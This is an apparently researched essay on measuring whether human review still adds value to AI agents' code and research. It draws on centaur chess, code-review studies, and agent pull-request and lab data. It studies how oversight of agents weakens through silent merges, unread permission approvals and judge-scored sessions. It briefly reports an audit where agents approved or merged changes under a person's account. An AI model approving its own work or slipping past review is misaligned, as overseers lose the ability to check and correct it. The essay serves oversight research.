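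Players who discussed the final in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* noticed that nobody except the last-placed player had won or lost more than two games. One of them checked a couple of the last-placed player's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even, so that player had probably lost them for reasons unrelated to chess. Another remembered a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

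### Nothing to add, or nothing that shows

One explanation is that people no longer add anything. Cowen anticipated this in 2013, when he wrote that even the most talented humans were close to contributing nothing, or less than nothing. The Algorithmic Bridge, which draws on an "obituary" for Advanced Chess by the writer Gwern, goes further, calling people "living handicaps."

The other explanation is that some people still find better moves, but opposing engines defend well enough to draw anyway. Jef Kaan, a correspondence player in the 2017 event, said he played better as a centaur because Stockfish still misjudged some positions and he could sense when an attack was worth trying. Ozymandias was unimpressed, and pointed out that in one of the games he believed Kaan had won, the opponent's prepared opening was poor from the start.

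Edwards gives another example, from the world championship final, where he spent 37 moves maneuvering until his opponent advanced a particular pawn. He believed he could force the pawn further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried something else and the game was drawn. He may have understood something the engines missed, but it did not change the result.

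This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone scores so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. It affects engines too. *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*, by Ajedrecista, describes a match in which two top engines drew 99 of 100 games. The single win was only weak evidence that the winner was stronger.

If adding a person made a team win 2% of its games, lose 1% and draw the rest, the team would need to play about 1,200 games before its expected lead reached two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. No centaur event has given one team close to that many games.

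The Top Chess Engine Championship gets around this by starting its games from risky, unbalanced openings, which give the engines more chances to go wrong, according to The Spectator. A player quoted in Ozymandias's thread reported that 20 of the 100 games in one of its finals were decisive. Others in the thread suggested a similar format for centaurs, with starting positions kept secret until shortly before the game and each side playing both colors. Letting engines also enter such a tournament on their own could help settle which explanation is right.

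For now, the explanation that people had stopped finding better moves fits the results at tournament speed slightly better. If people were still finding them, they should have beaten the weaker engines in 2017 noticeably more often than the strong engines did, and Ozymandias's ratings show no sign of that. For correspondence chess the question is open, because a table of results doesn't show which players copied their engine's first choice.

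A lab can run into the same ceiling if it measures human review only on tasks its agents nearly always get right. Review will then appear to add nothing, even if it would help a lot on harder tasks. The lab can fix this in the same way, by including enough tasks that its agents are likely to fail.

### How far the comparison carries

Chess has fixed rules, and every game ends in a result that everyone accepts. When human help stopped improving the engines' play, players could see it in the standings within a few years. Flawed research often produces no such signal, so a lab could take much longer to notice that its reviewers were no longer improving the work.

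Most experts expect perfect play by both sides in chess to lead to a draw, so a high share of draws suggests that few mistakes are left to catch, in which case it does no harm if people contribute little. Research has no known best result, so an agent that passes every test may only have reached the limit of what the tests can detect.

The goal in chess is fixed, whereas choosing the question is a large part of research. People could keep contributing to that choice long after they have stopped finding bugs in AI-written work, but whether they choose better than models needs to be measured separately.

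The chess record offers only limited reassurance about the value of human review. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's later view that centaur players at first handled strategy while the programs handled tactics. As the programs improved, the players moved towards "quality control," checking that the suggested moves suited their broader plans. Reviewers of AI-written code now do similar work, and in chess this stage came just before people stopped making a visible difference.

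In one respect, chess probably makes people look more useful than they would be in research. Centaurs gained much of their advantage by preparing for particular opponents, as Alcala did. A researcher testing whether duplicates harm a model has no opponent to prepare for.

The chess finding that seems most likely to carry over is that a person can improve on a much stronger machine. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) simulated this by pairing a program that imitates human moves with an engine that had learned by playing against itself. In principle, the pair could play considerably better together than either could alone. The difficulty is knowing when to trust each partner, and a network trained to make that choice, with no chess expertise, did better than an expert. So a reviewer doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent to be useful, but a machine may eventually be better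 at deciding when to rely on the reviewer.

Time probably matters in both settings. In Cowen's account, people had long added nothing in one-minute games, their value was becoming doubtful in 90-minute games, and they still helped when each move could take a day. If review follows the same pattern, quick approvals will stop affecting outcomes first, and slow, careful reading of a research plan will matter for longer. This is a guess based only on chess, but a lab could check it by recording how long each review takes.

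### Why people kept believing in centaurs

Wilkenfeld wrote in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* in spring 2019 that human–computer teams were better than any computer playing alone, although Ozymandias had called the difference negligible two years earlier. As late as September 2025, Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* presented the León match as an attempt to prove that a human guiding a computer was the strongest combination, and called this a profound insight for today's debates about AI. The match could not have proved this because no engine played alone in it.

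The belief survived partly because hardly anyone was still testing it. Ozymandias's chronology lists only three notable sponsored events in the decade after the last PAL/CSS tournament in 2008. The 2010 games were too fast for teams to finish, so only the 2014 and 2017 events were left to test the belief. The engines kept improving between events.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped chess research published since 2023 and found that only 7 of 84 studies evaluated whether people and AI do better together. None of the studies of language models did. They also warn that an improvement in human play doesn't show that the team beats the machine. A club player with Stockfish will beat almost any unaided human, but would probably do better still by letting Stockfish choose every move.

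A lab could easily make the same mistake by showing that its researchers get more done with agents than without them. That comparison doesn't measure what the researchers add to the agents. Even a comparison with agents working alone goes out of date, and one from two models ago is about as outdated as the 2005 freestyle tournament was in 2019.

Any such comparison also depends on reliable records of which work a person influenced. In 2017, Ozymandias compared the tournament's database with how people had actually played and found eight entries that listed a centaur as an engine or an engine as a centaur. He sent in corrections and, by his account, the organizers responded by deleting all the centaur labels.

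## What reviewers caught when people wrote the code

A lab can't say that human review catches less than it used to unless it knows what review caught before agents wrote the code. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, first in teams that met to go through code together and later among colleagues who commented on each other's changes in a review tool. Most researchers counted what reviewers found, but few could count what reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many defects a piece of real code contains. We therefore have good evidence about what a typical review comment concerned, but the detection rate, which a lab would most like to compare, is much less certain.

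### Inspections at IBM

The classic detection rates come from formal reviews at IBM, which *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes. About four people prepared separately and then met under a trained moderator. They covered every piece of logic at least once, looked for common types of error, and wrote down what they found without discussing how to fix it. Fagan recommended sessions of no more than two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

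At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests and preparation for the acceptance test found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections had therefore found 82% of the known errors. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors.

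Both figures are probably too high, because the total includes only errors that somebody eventually found. The figures also combine two inspections, one of the design and one of the code, and Aetna's comes from a single small program.

The inspections came before testing, so the tests might have caught many of the 38 errors anyway. Fagan argued for inspecting first largely because fixing an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than fixing it late.

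### What reviewers commented on

Many companies have since replaced these meetings with a lighter process, in which colleagues read a change in their own time and comment on it in a tool. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied a process between these two. They observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, where people read the code first and then met, and collected the results of 23 student reviews. They classified each finding by whether it affected what the program did. About 75% did not, and instead concerned problems such as unclear names, missing comments and functions that belonged elsewhere.

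Later studies found a similar pattern. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified 570 comments from 200 discussions at Microsoft. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gave further figures from Microsoft. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that people made to code under review.

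| Study | What the researchers counted | Faults in how the program works | Readability, structure and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings | About 20% | Over 70% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings | 13% | Over 70% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments | 14% | 29% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Reviewers' comments | About 15%, including possible faults | At least 50% |
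| *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | Over 1,400 changes | About 25% | About 75% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Bacchelli and Bird also counted questions about the code and the code authors' answers, which lowers both their percentages. Czerwonka and colleagues' paper is a short outline of a talk and gives no sample size.

Developers expected reviews to find more bugs than they did. Of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews. But most of the 78 comments about defects concerned small logical slips, such as an unusual input that the author had forgotten. Only six raised a high-level problem, and only five raised a security problem.

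*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) surveyed Google engineers about one of their recently reviewed changes. Only 2 of the 44 who replied said the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 considered review at Google valuable. With so few replies, the true share of changes in which review found a bug could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. But Google was committing about 20,000 changes per workday, so even 1% would mean review caught about 200 bugs a day.

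The percentages in the table are shares of review comments, not detection rates. If 3 of a reviewer's 20 comments concern faults, she may have found all 3 faults in the change, or 3 out of 30. If her team then installs a formatting tool that makes 10 of her other comments unnecessary, the share of comments about faults doubles to 30%, although she catches the same number of faults as before.

A small share of findings can also be a lot of faults. In the company reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, functional faults made up 20% of the findings, or eight or nine per review. The programmers had already tested this code quickly, although some of the changes were thousands of lines long.

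Testing before review also affects the mix of faults that reviewers find. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared their results with older data, including a student experiment with only minimal testing before review. In that experiment, functional faults made up a larger share of what reviewers found, probably because tests had not already removed them. If an agent tests its code thoroughly before asking for review, an even larger share of people's comments should therefore concern maintenance, even if they read as carefully as before.

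Tools could have done some of this work before AI reviewers existed. According to a study of seven open-source projects, quoted in the blog post *What are code reviews really good for?*, software could accurately detect 38% of the defects the study identified. This suggests some overlap between what reviewers and tools can catch, but it doesn't show how much reviewers overlapped with the tools those projects ran.

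The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but 67% by the third review. They may have rated familiar reviewers more kindly, but the increase fits the survey answers. It also gives some support to Chan and colleagues' warning that researchers who do less hands-on work could get worse at spotting errors.

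### What review was good for besides faults

Comments about maintenance can save a lot of work later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment on two systems that did the same thing, one with less well-structured code. In that system, adding a feature took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer.

Reviewers also changed designs. At the company, 55% of maintenance findings concerned structure, such as whether to move a function or solve the problem more simply, and only about a tenth concerned layout. Experienced developers sometimes noticed that the software needed a whole new component, which the students never noticed.

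The value of finding maintenance problems depends on how long the code will last. Mäntylä and Lassenius see little sense in looking for them in code that nobody will modify. A lab may use its training library for years but run the script for a single experiment only once. Most of what reviewers traditionally found would hardly matter for that script, so the value of reviewing it would depend mainly on the functional faults.

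An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also exposed engineers to more of the code. They had edited or reviewed clearly more files than they had edited, though an engineer can open a file without understanding it. Engineers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Reviewers may have had fewer questions as they and the engineers got to know the code, or experienced engineers may write better code.

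*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a finding that information can reach up to 85% of participating developers after an average of three reviews. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) compared a survey of people who write software for researchers with an earlier study. Both groups mentioned better code and shared knowledge as benefits, and both named lack of time as the biggest obstacle. These are opinions, but they concern software that is closer to an AI lab's experiments than a web browser or an office program is.

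### Did closely reviewed code have fewer defects?

Counting review comments can't show whether the software improved. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) linked reviews to defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They studied three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images and 3D graphics.

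Coverage was the share of a component's changes that had been reviewed. The measures of participation were how many changes only the author had approved, how many nobody had discussed and how many had passed review suspiciously fast.

In Qt 5.0, 18% of the components with full coverage had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the rest, and the number of defects did not differ significantly between the two groups. In Qt 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

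Raw comparisons like these can mislead because people tend to review risky work more closely. In the invented example below, close review halves the defect rate.

| | Closely reviewed | Of these, defective | Lightly reviewed | Of these, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 450 | 90 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Routine changes | 50 | 1 (2%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| All changes | 500 | 91 (18%) | 500 | 38 (8%) |

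Close review helps with both kinds of change, yet the closely reviewed changes contain more than twice as many defects overall.

The bias can also make review look more effective than it is. Some of Qt 5.0's most defective components belonged to a subsystem for serial ports, which began in an experimental area with lax review rules. The lack of review may have let defects through, but the experimental code may also have had more defects to begin with.

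McIntosh and colleagues adjusted for such differences with regression models, which estimate how defects vary with review among otherwise similar components. They considered each component's size, complexity, amount of recent change, earlier defects and number of authors, and dropped measures that were too closely correlated with each other or explained too little.

Higher review coverage was significantly associated with fewer defects in two of the four releases studied. Among fully covered components, a larger share of undiscussed changes was associated with more defects in all three releases with enough data. The largest estimate was five additional defects in a Qt 5.0 component where at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors. This is a worst-case figure, because the researchers rounded every fraction up. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review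 Practices* (2015), a longer version of the study, added reviewers' expertise and again found a link with quality.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalyzed the Qt data and repeated the study on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review on defects changed from release to release and depended on which measures the analysts kept. Analysts have to drop some measures because many of them rise and fall together, but deciding which to drop is partly a matter of judgment. Krutauz and colleagues' model, for instance, included earlier defects, which the longer study's model for Qt left out.

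Removing every review measure barely reduced the share of variation in defects that the models explained, from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

They also used Bayesian networks, which separate direct links between measures from indirect ones, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Files with many earlier defects tended to have both more changes that nobody discussed and more later defects, which alone would make a lack of discussion look harmful.

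This seriously weakens the claim that lax review caused Qt's defects, but it doesn't show that review had no effect. If every component were reviewed equally well, review would explain none of the differences in their defect counts, however many defects it prevented. Chrome requires review of every change, so its data provide little evidence about what would happen without it. Adjusting for earlier defects can also hide a real effect, because poor review may have let those defects through.

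A much larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), has the same difficulty. It examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Files that received more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but reviewers may have commented most on files that were already troublesome. Appearing in a later bug fix is also a crude outcome, because more than half the files did so and it doesn't prove that the reviewed change caused the bug.

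### Large changes and fast reading

There is better evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file in a large change. In Rahman and colleagues' data, each additional file in a pull request reduced any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would reduce the odds by 60%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a reviewer who always wrote five comments would comment on a smaller share of a larger change.

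Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people reviewed code with bugs in known places. Reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than one in the last, and they spent much less time on the later files. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully reviewers read it.

How small a change should be is less clear. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful feedback dropped only when changes reached about 20 files. In Rahman and colleagues' study, pull requests with around ten files had a lower rate of later bug fixes than smaller or larger ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Many small changes may also be repairs to code that was already causing trouble.

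*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), a replication of earlier work, found that reviewers look at the main code first and are more likely to neglect the tests when a pull request changes a lot of main code. Neglecting tests could matter more when agents write the code, because an agent that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

The evidence on reading speed is weaker. McIntosh and colleagues called a review hasty if reviewers approved the change at more than 200 lines per hour, a limit from a study of student projects. Hasty reviews were significantly associated with more defects in only one release, Qt 5.1. But the researchers had to measure speed by the time from upload to approval, so a change that waited overnight and was then read for ten seconds would have counted as slowly reviewed.

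Fagan's figures don't support a universal speed limit either. He gave a rate of 150 lines per hour for systems code, where inspections found about two thirds of the known errors. Aetna's team inspected 539 statements per hour and found 82%, presumably because its program was easier to read. A rule that the blog Entropic Thoughts credits to the 2010 book *Making Software* allows about 300 lines per hour. None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to read similar code at different speeds.

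Sadowski and colleagues had a better measure of review time, based on logs of when Google's reviewers opened, viewed and commented on changes. They estimated that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. The median change had only 24 lines, and most changes received no comments apart from the approval. Silent approvals were normal at Google before agents, so a lab can't take them as a sign that review has declined. But a lab with similar logs from before agents could check whether its reviewers now spend less time on each line.

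## Records of how people review AI-written changes

By the end of 2025, researchers could download the records of almost a million pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub. AI labs keep similar records of how their own staff work with agents but publish only summaries. Both kinds of record show what reviewers did, such as approving a change or taking over from an agent halfway through, but not what would have happened without the reviewer. A lab therefore has to work out which explanations it can rule out from the numbers.

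### Rejections and silent merges

Most of the public studies use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests identified as agents' work from bot accounts, the labels that agent platforms add and the details stored with each change. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that AIDev covers 932,791 pull requests. A subset of 33,596, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, also includes the review comments, the decisions and the code. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the changes in this subset and Claude Code only 1%, so an average over the subset mostly describes Codex as it was in 2025.

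People rejected many of the agents' changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. The projects had merged 6,774 of them (61%). The researchers inspected 364 merged changes by hand and saw no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer in 79%, and human involvement in 15%.

If that sample is typical, the projects rejected 39 of every 100 pull requests, merged about 48 without any visible feedback or edits, and merged about 9 with some human involvement. The remaining few fit none of these descriptions. People in these projects therefore seem to have affected outcomes mainly by rejecting changes and much less often by improving them.

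Projects reject some changes for reasons other than faults. A developer may ask an agent for three versions of a change and keep one, or may lose interest in the feature. Tests would also have caught some of the bad changes without human review. Still, review seems unlikely to be just a formality in projects that reject more than a third of the changes agents submit.

The silent merges are harder to interpret because people may have checked the code before the pull request existed. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), AIDev doesn't distinguish changes that agents submitted on their own from those that a person asked for. With GitHub's Copilot, a maintainer assigns a reported problem to the agent, which writes the fix and opens the pull request, possibly before anyone has seen the code. Another developer might spend an hour correcting an agent and read every line before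 opening the pull request. If both changes merge without a comment, they look the same in the data.

### Agents' changes next to people's

Three studies compared agents' pull requests with people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) used only projects with both kinds, which matters because some projects review everything and others almost nothing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated each rate for each project before averaging, so that the largest projects would not dominate the average. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) compared agents' pull requests from AIDev's popular projects with 6,618 pull requests by human developers.

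| Share of pull requests | Agents' | People's | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a review by a person or an agent | 71% | 65% | *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* |
| With no review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |
| Merged with no human review | 34.5% | 30.5% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |
| Merged by the submitter (merged ones only) | 77.5% | 57.6% | *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* |

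Agents' changes appear to get slightly more scrutiny in the first row because it includes reviews by other agents. Other agents were the only reviewers for 58% of the agents' changes that had a review, so a person reviewed only about 30% of all the agents' changes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that have adopted coding agents.

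When people did comment on agents' changes, they were often telling the agent what to do next. That can usefully redirect the work, but the study sorted comments by the kind of interaction and didn't assess their technical quality, so it can't show how many defects the comments exposed.

The gap in the third row is small, perhaps because the researchers identified agents by their accounts. AI-written code that people submitted from their own accounts would count as human-written, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

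The last row probably exaggerates the difference. If a developer has an agent write a change, then opens and merges the pull request from her own account, she is recorded as merging her own work. But she didn't write the code, so she may have reviewed it as carefully as a colleague would. A human author who merges his own pull request is approving code he wrote himself, and possibly nobody else has looked at it.

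Agents' changes also take longer to discuss once a discussion starts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that in the 278,790 review conversations mentioned earlier, human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is consistent with the finding that half of agents' pull requests have no review comments, because the number of rounds per discussion covers only changes that someone discussed. A lab that looked only at its review conversations might therefore conclude that its reviewers were working harder, even if they were skipping a growing share of the changes.

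### Has review of agents' changes recovered?

Review of agents' changes seems to have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of projects that merged all their agents' changes without review fell from over 50% at first to about 12% in February 2026. The share that did the same with people's changes stayed at about 14%.

This measure can fall without anyone reviewing a larger share of the changes. Suppose that half of all agents' changes skip review at random. A project that merges one such change has a 50% chance of reviewing none, while a project that merges three has a 12.5% chance. Projects that merge more agent-written changes will therefore look more careful, even if their reviewing habits stay the same. The share of changes that skip review is a better measure for a lab because it doesn't depend on how many changes each project merges.

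Projects also appear to choose which agents' changes to review. In projects that merged changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate ranged from 8% to 14% across types. The researchers suggest that projects are sorting agents' changes by how risky they seem.

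Sorting changes by risk makes sense when reviewers are short of time, but reviewing tests less carefully may be a mistake. A faulty test doesn't break the product, but it can let later defects through, and the reviewer of the next change will probably take a passing test as evidence that the code works. If a lab finds the same pattern in its own records, it could have people read the tests and rely more on automated checks for refactoring.

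### Who approved it, and how fast

An approval under a person's name doesn't always come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an audit at a financial technology startup, where agents had opened nearly all the pull requests from one lead's account. The researchers searched the transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approved or merged changes. They also checked whether someone other than the author had approved the final version of the code before it was merged. Without that check, an agent could revise the code after the approval and the record would still look complete.

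Permission requests from coding agents create another kind of approval record. An agent may ask before it runs a command or deletes a file, and the user then allows or refuses it. A very high approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading these requests or that the agent has become trustworthy. In the invented example below, two teams have the same approval rate but very different oversight.

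| Per 100 requests | Reliable agent, careful user | Unreliable agent, careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user should refuse | 3 | 15 |
| Bad requests refused | 3 | 2 |
| Good requests refused | 0 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 13 |

To interpret the approval rate, a lab needs to know how many of the requests users should have refused. Experts could judge a random sample of the requests afterwards, without seeing what the users decided.

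The time a reviewer takes to decide gives a little evidence of whether they read the change. Someone who approves a 40-line command within a second can't have read it, but someone who takes a minute may or may not have. Time to merge has the same limitation, because a change may spend most of that time in a queue. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, agents' changes merge several times faster than people's, which puts an upper limit on how long anyone can have read them on the pull request page.

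Users can also let an agent run commands without asking and interrupt it only when something looks wrong. The log then contains few permission requests, and interruptions become the main visible sign of oversight. An experienced user might approve nearly everything automatically and still supervise well, because she follows the direction of the work instead of judging each command. A lab that tracked only approvals would wrongly conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

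But interruptions are just as ambiguous. They become rarer when the agent makes fewer mistakes, and also when the user stops watching or changes her mind less often about what she wants.

### From a comment to a change, and from a merge to a fix

A lab can get closer to measuring outcomes by tracking how often review comments lead to code changes. If reviewers leave 200 comments and 120 of them lead to changes, the comment-to-change rate is 60%. When people write the code, this rate partly reflects whether the comments are good, because a busy author will object to a pointless request.

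Agents are more likely than human authors to do what a review comment asks. If they comply with almost every comment, the rate at which comments lead to changes could approach 100% even if every comment is about variable names or the requested changes make the code worse. So a lab shouldn't compare the rate for agents with the rate from when people wrote the code. It could instead count only the changes that fix a fault serious enough to matter, or turn the comments into tests, as Zhang and colleagues did for their benchmark.

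Comments can also come before a rejection. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, agents' changes with more reviewer comments were less likely to merge. The comments may have persuaded projects to reject the changes, or reviewers may have commented more on bad code. Either way, a comment-to-change rate would leave out cases where reviewers stopped a change and its author then abandoned it.

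Records of whether a team reverted (undid) or repaired a change after merging it are more informative. Suppose reviewers at a lab now ask for half as many corrections per 1,000 changes as they did a year ago. If reverts and later repairs have also halved, the agents have probably improved, but if reverts and repairs have doubled, reviewers are probably letting more defects through.

Reverts and repairs take time to appear, though, and many defects never lead to either. Nobody repairs a script that ran once for an experiment and was then forgotten. An agent may also replace a faulty function while working on something else, without anyone noticing the fault. If people have stopped reading the code, they may find fewer defects, so the numbers of reverts and repairs could both fall even though the code is getting worse.

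One public record of corrections to AI-written research comes from mathematics. OpenAI published a collection of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More fixes followed later that month. Anyone can count the corrections in the public revision history. But outsiders had a reason to read these proofs and could check them line by line. An internal report on whether to remove duplicate documents would have far fewer readers, and they might have to train the models again to check its conclusion.

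### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

Staff at Anthropic correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks has risen from 26% to 76%. Less checking could explain part of both trends. Staff who check less may make fewer corrections, and the Claude judge that scores the sessions counts corrections against the agent.

A rough calculation limits how much of the increase in the success rate this could explain. If the earlier rate of 26% was accurate and Claude has not improved since, 74 of every 100 sessions would still be failures. For the success rate to reach 76%, users would have to leave 50 of those failures uncorrected and the judge would have to miss all 50.

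If the judge detected at least half of the failures that users left uncorrected, the rate could not rise above 63%. So unless the judge is very poor, Claude must have improved. But a smaller distortion is quite possible. If Claude's true success rate were 60%, users and the judge would only have to miss 16 of the 40 failures in every 100 tasks for the measured rate to be 76%. Anthropic gives no error rate for the judge, so we can't tell how large the distortion is.

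The judge may also count a good session as a failure because a user who didn't yet trust the agent corrected it when it was about to get the answer right. If users have since learned to leave the agent alone, the increase comes partly from better supervision and partly from better work by the agent. The mix of tasks may also have changed, although Anthropic mentions workload changes only as a cause of short-term fluctuations.

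The judge should be more reliable on tasks whose results are easy to check. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. The judge had good evidence in this case because it is easy to tell whether a job has crashed.

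The invented experiment on duplicate documents is the opposite case. The agent finishes both training runs and writes a clear report, and the researcher thanks it and moves on. One model trained for longer than the other, but nothing in the session would alert a judge who didn't think to ask. A judge would probably mark this as a success for the same reason the researcher accepted the report.

To tell whether corrections are falling because the agents' work is better or because people check it less carefully, a lab could have experts redo the important parts of a random sample of sessions that the judge marked as successes. If the experts find that 5% of these sessions actually failed both this year and next, while corrections keep falling, the agents are improving. If that share rises from 5% to 20%, people are missing more. The sample should also include sessions that the judge marked as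 failures, and the experts shouldn't know which are which, because people look harder for faults when they expect to find some.

Follow-up requests are a similar measure from outside the labs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

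The other two thirds of the answers may have been fine, or the scientists may have checked them by hand, which the chat wouldn't show. The comparison by expertise is more useful because it suggests that people don't follow up at random, although the AI may also have made more obvious mistakes on the harder requests. A lab could watch for the same difference among its own staff. It would be a worrying sign if they began to follow up on difficult requests no more often than on easy ones while the agents still made more mistakes on the difficult ones.

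Anthropic has since published a broader measure of how much work it delegates. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. (The earlier success rate of 26% is unrelated.) Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's ratings.

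By this definition, a person supervises every task that Claude leads. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The task would count the same way whether the engineer studied the repair for an hour or answered "yes" from a phone.

### The bugs that got past everyone

Anthropic's retrospective analysis found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a better measure of outcomes because each of these bugs had caused real problems. But the sample contains only bugs that had escaped every existing check.

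Suppose engineers and their tests caught 900 of 1,000 bugs, and an AI reviewer would have caught 33 of the 100 they missed. The AI reviewer would be a valuable addition, but this wouldn't show that it is better than the engineers, because nobody has checked how many of the other 900 bugs it would have found.

In the terms of the earlier formula, the analysis estimates what AI review adds to the old process. Estimating what people add to AI review would require the reverse analysis. Anthropic could collect changes whose bugs got past the AI reviewer after its introduction, mix them with harmless changes, and count how many of the buggy ones a careful human reviewer catches. The harmless changes are necessary because a person who knows that every change caused an incident will read far more suspiciously than usual. Including them would also make it possible to count each reviewer's false alarms,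 which matters if engineers have to investigate every warning.

Flawed experiments are harder to collect than incidents on a chat site. A lab that wanted a similar sample for research could start with conclusions it later reversed and ask which reviewer would have noticed the original mistake. It would probably find fewer cases, and they would be the ones someone had a reason to revisit.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

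The share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI finish alone doubled to 46% between March and October. EconoTimes reports that success varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so better agents may not be the whole explanation. This could matter a lot because success rates differ so much between task types. If a lab gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, they would succeed on 52% overall. If monitoring tasks then became three quarters of the total, the rate would rise to about 66% without the agents getting better at either type.

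Choosing what to delegate is a human contribution. A researcher who has learned that agents are good at watching training runs but bad at writing serving code will have them monitor more runs and will write more of the serving code herself. Her judgment improves the results, but it appears in the data as less human intervention.

The other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks include both those that succeeded after someone stepped in and those that failed. A lab that wants to measure the value of human help needs to separate the two. In an invented example, agents finish 46 of 100 tasks alone, finish 30 with help and fail at 24. Help decided the outcome of at most 30 tasks, and probably fewer, since agents may have been about to solve some of them anyway. This upper limit falls as agents finish more tasks alone. If they finished 90 alone, help during the work could change the outcome of at most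 10.

But this calculation accepts the 46 unaided successes as reported. OpenAI's September figures, which relied on an AI classifier, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This removed many of the tasks where human review might matter most, because an experiment that ends with a plausible but unconfirmed conclusion is more likely to be left out than a bug fix that passes its tests.

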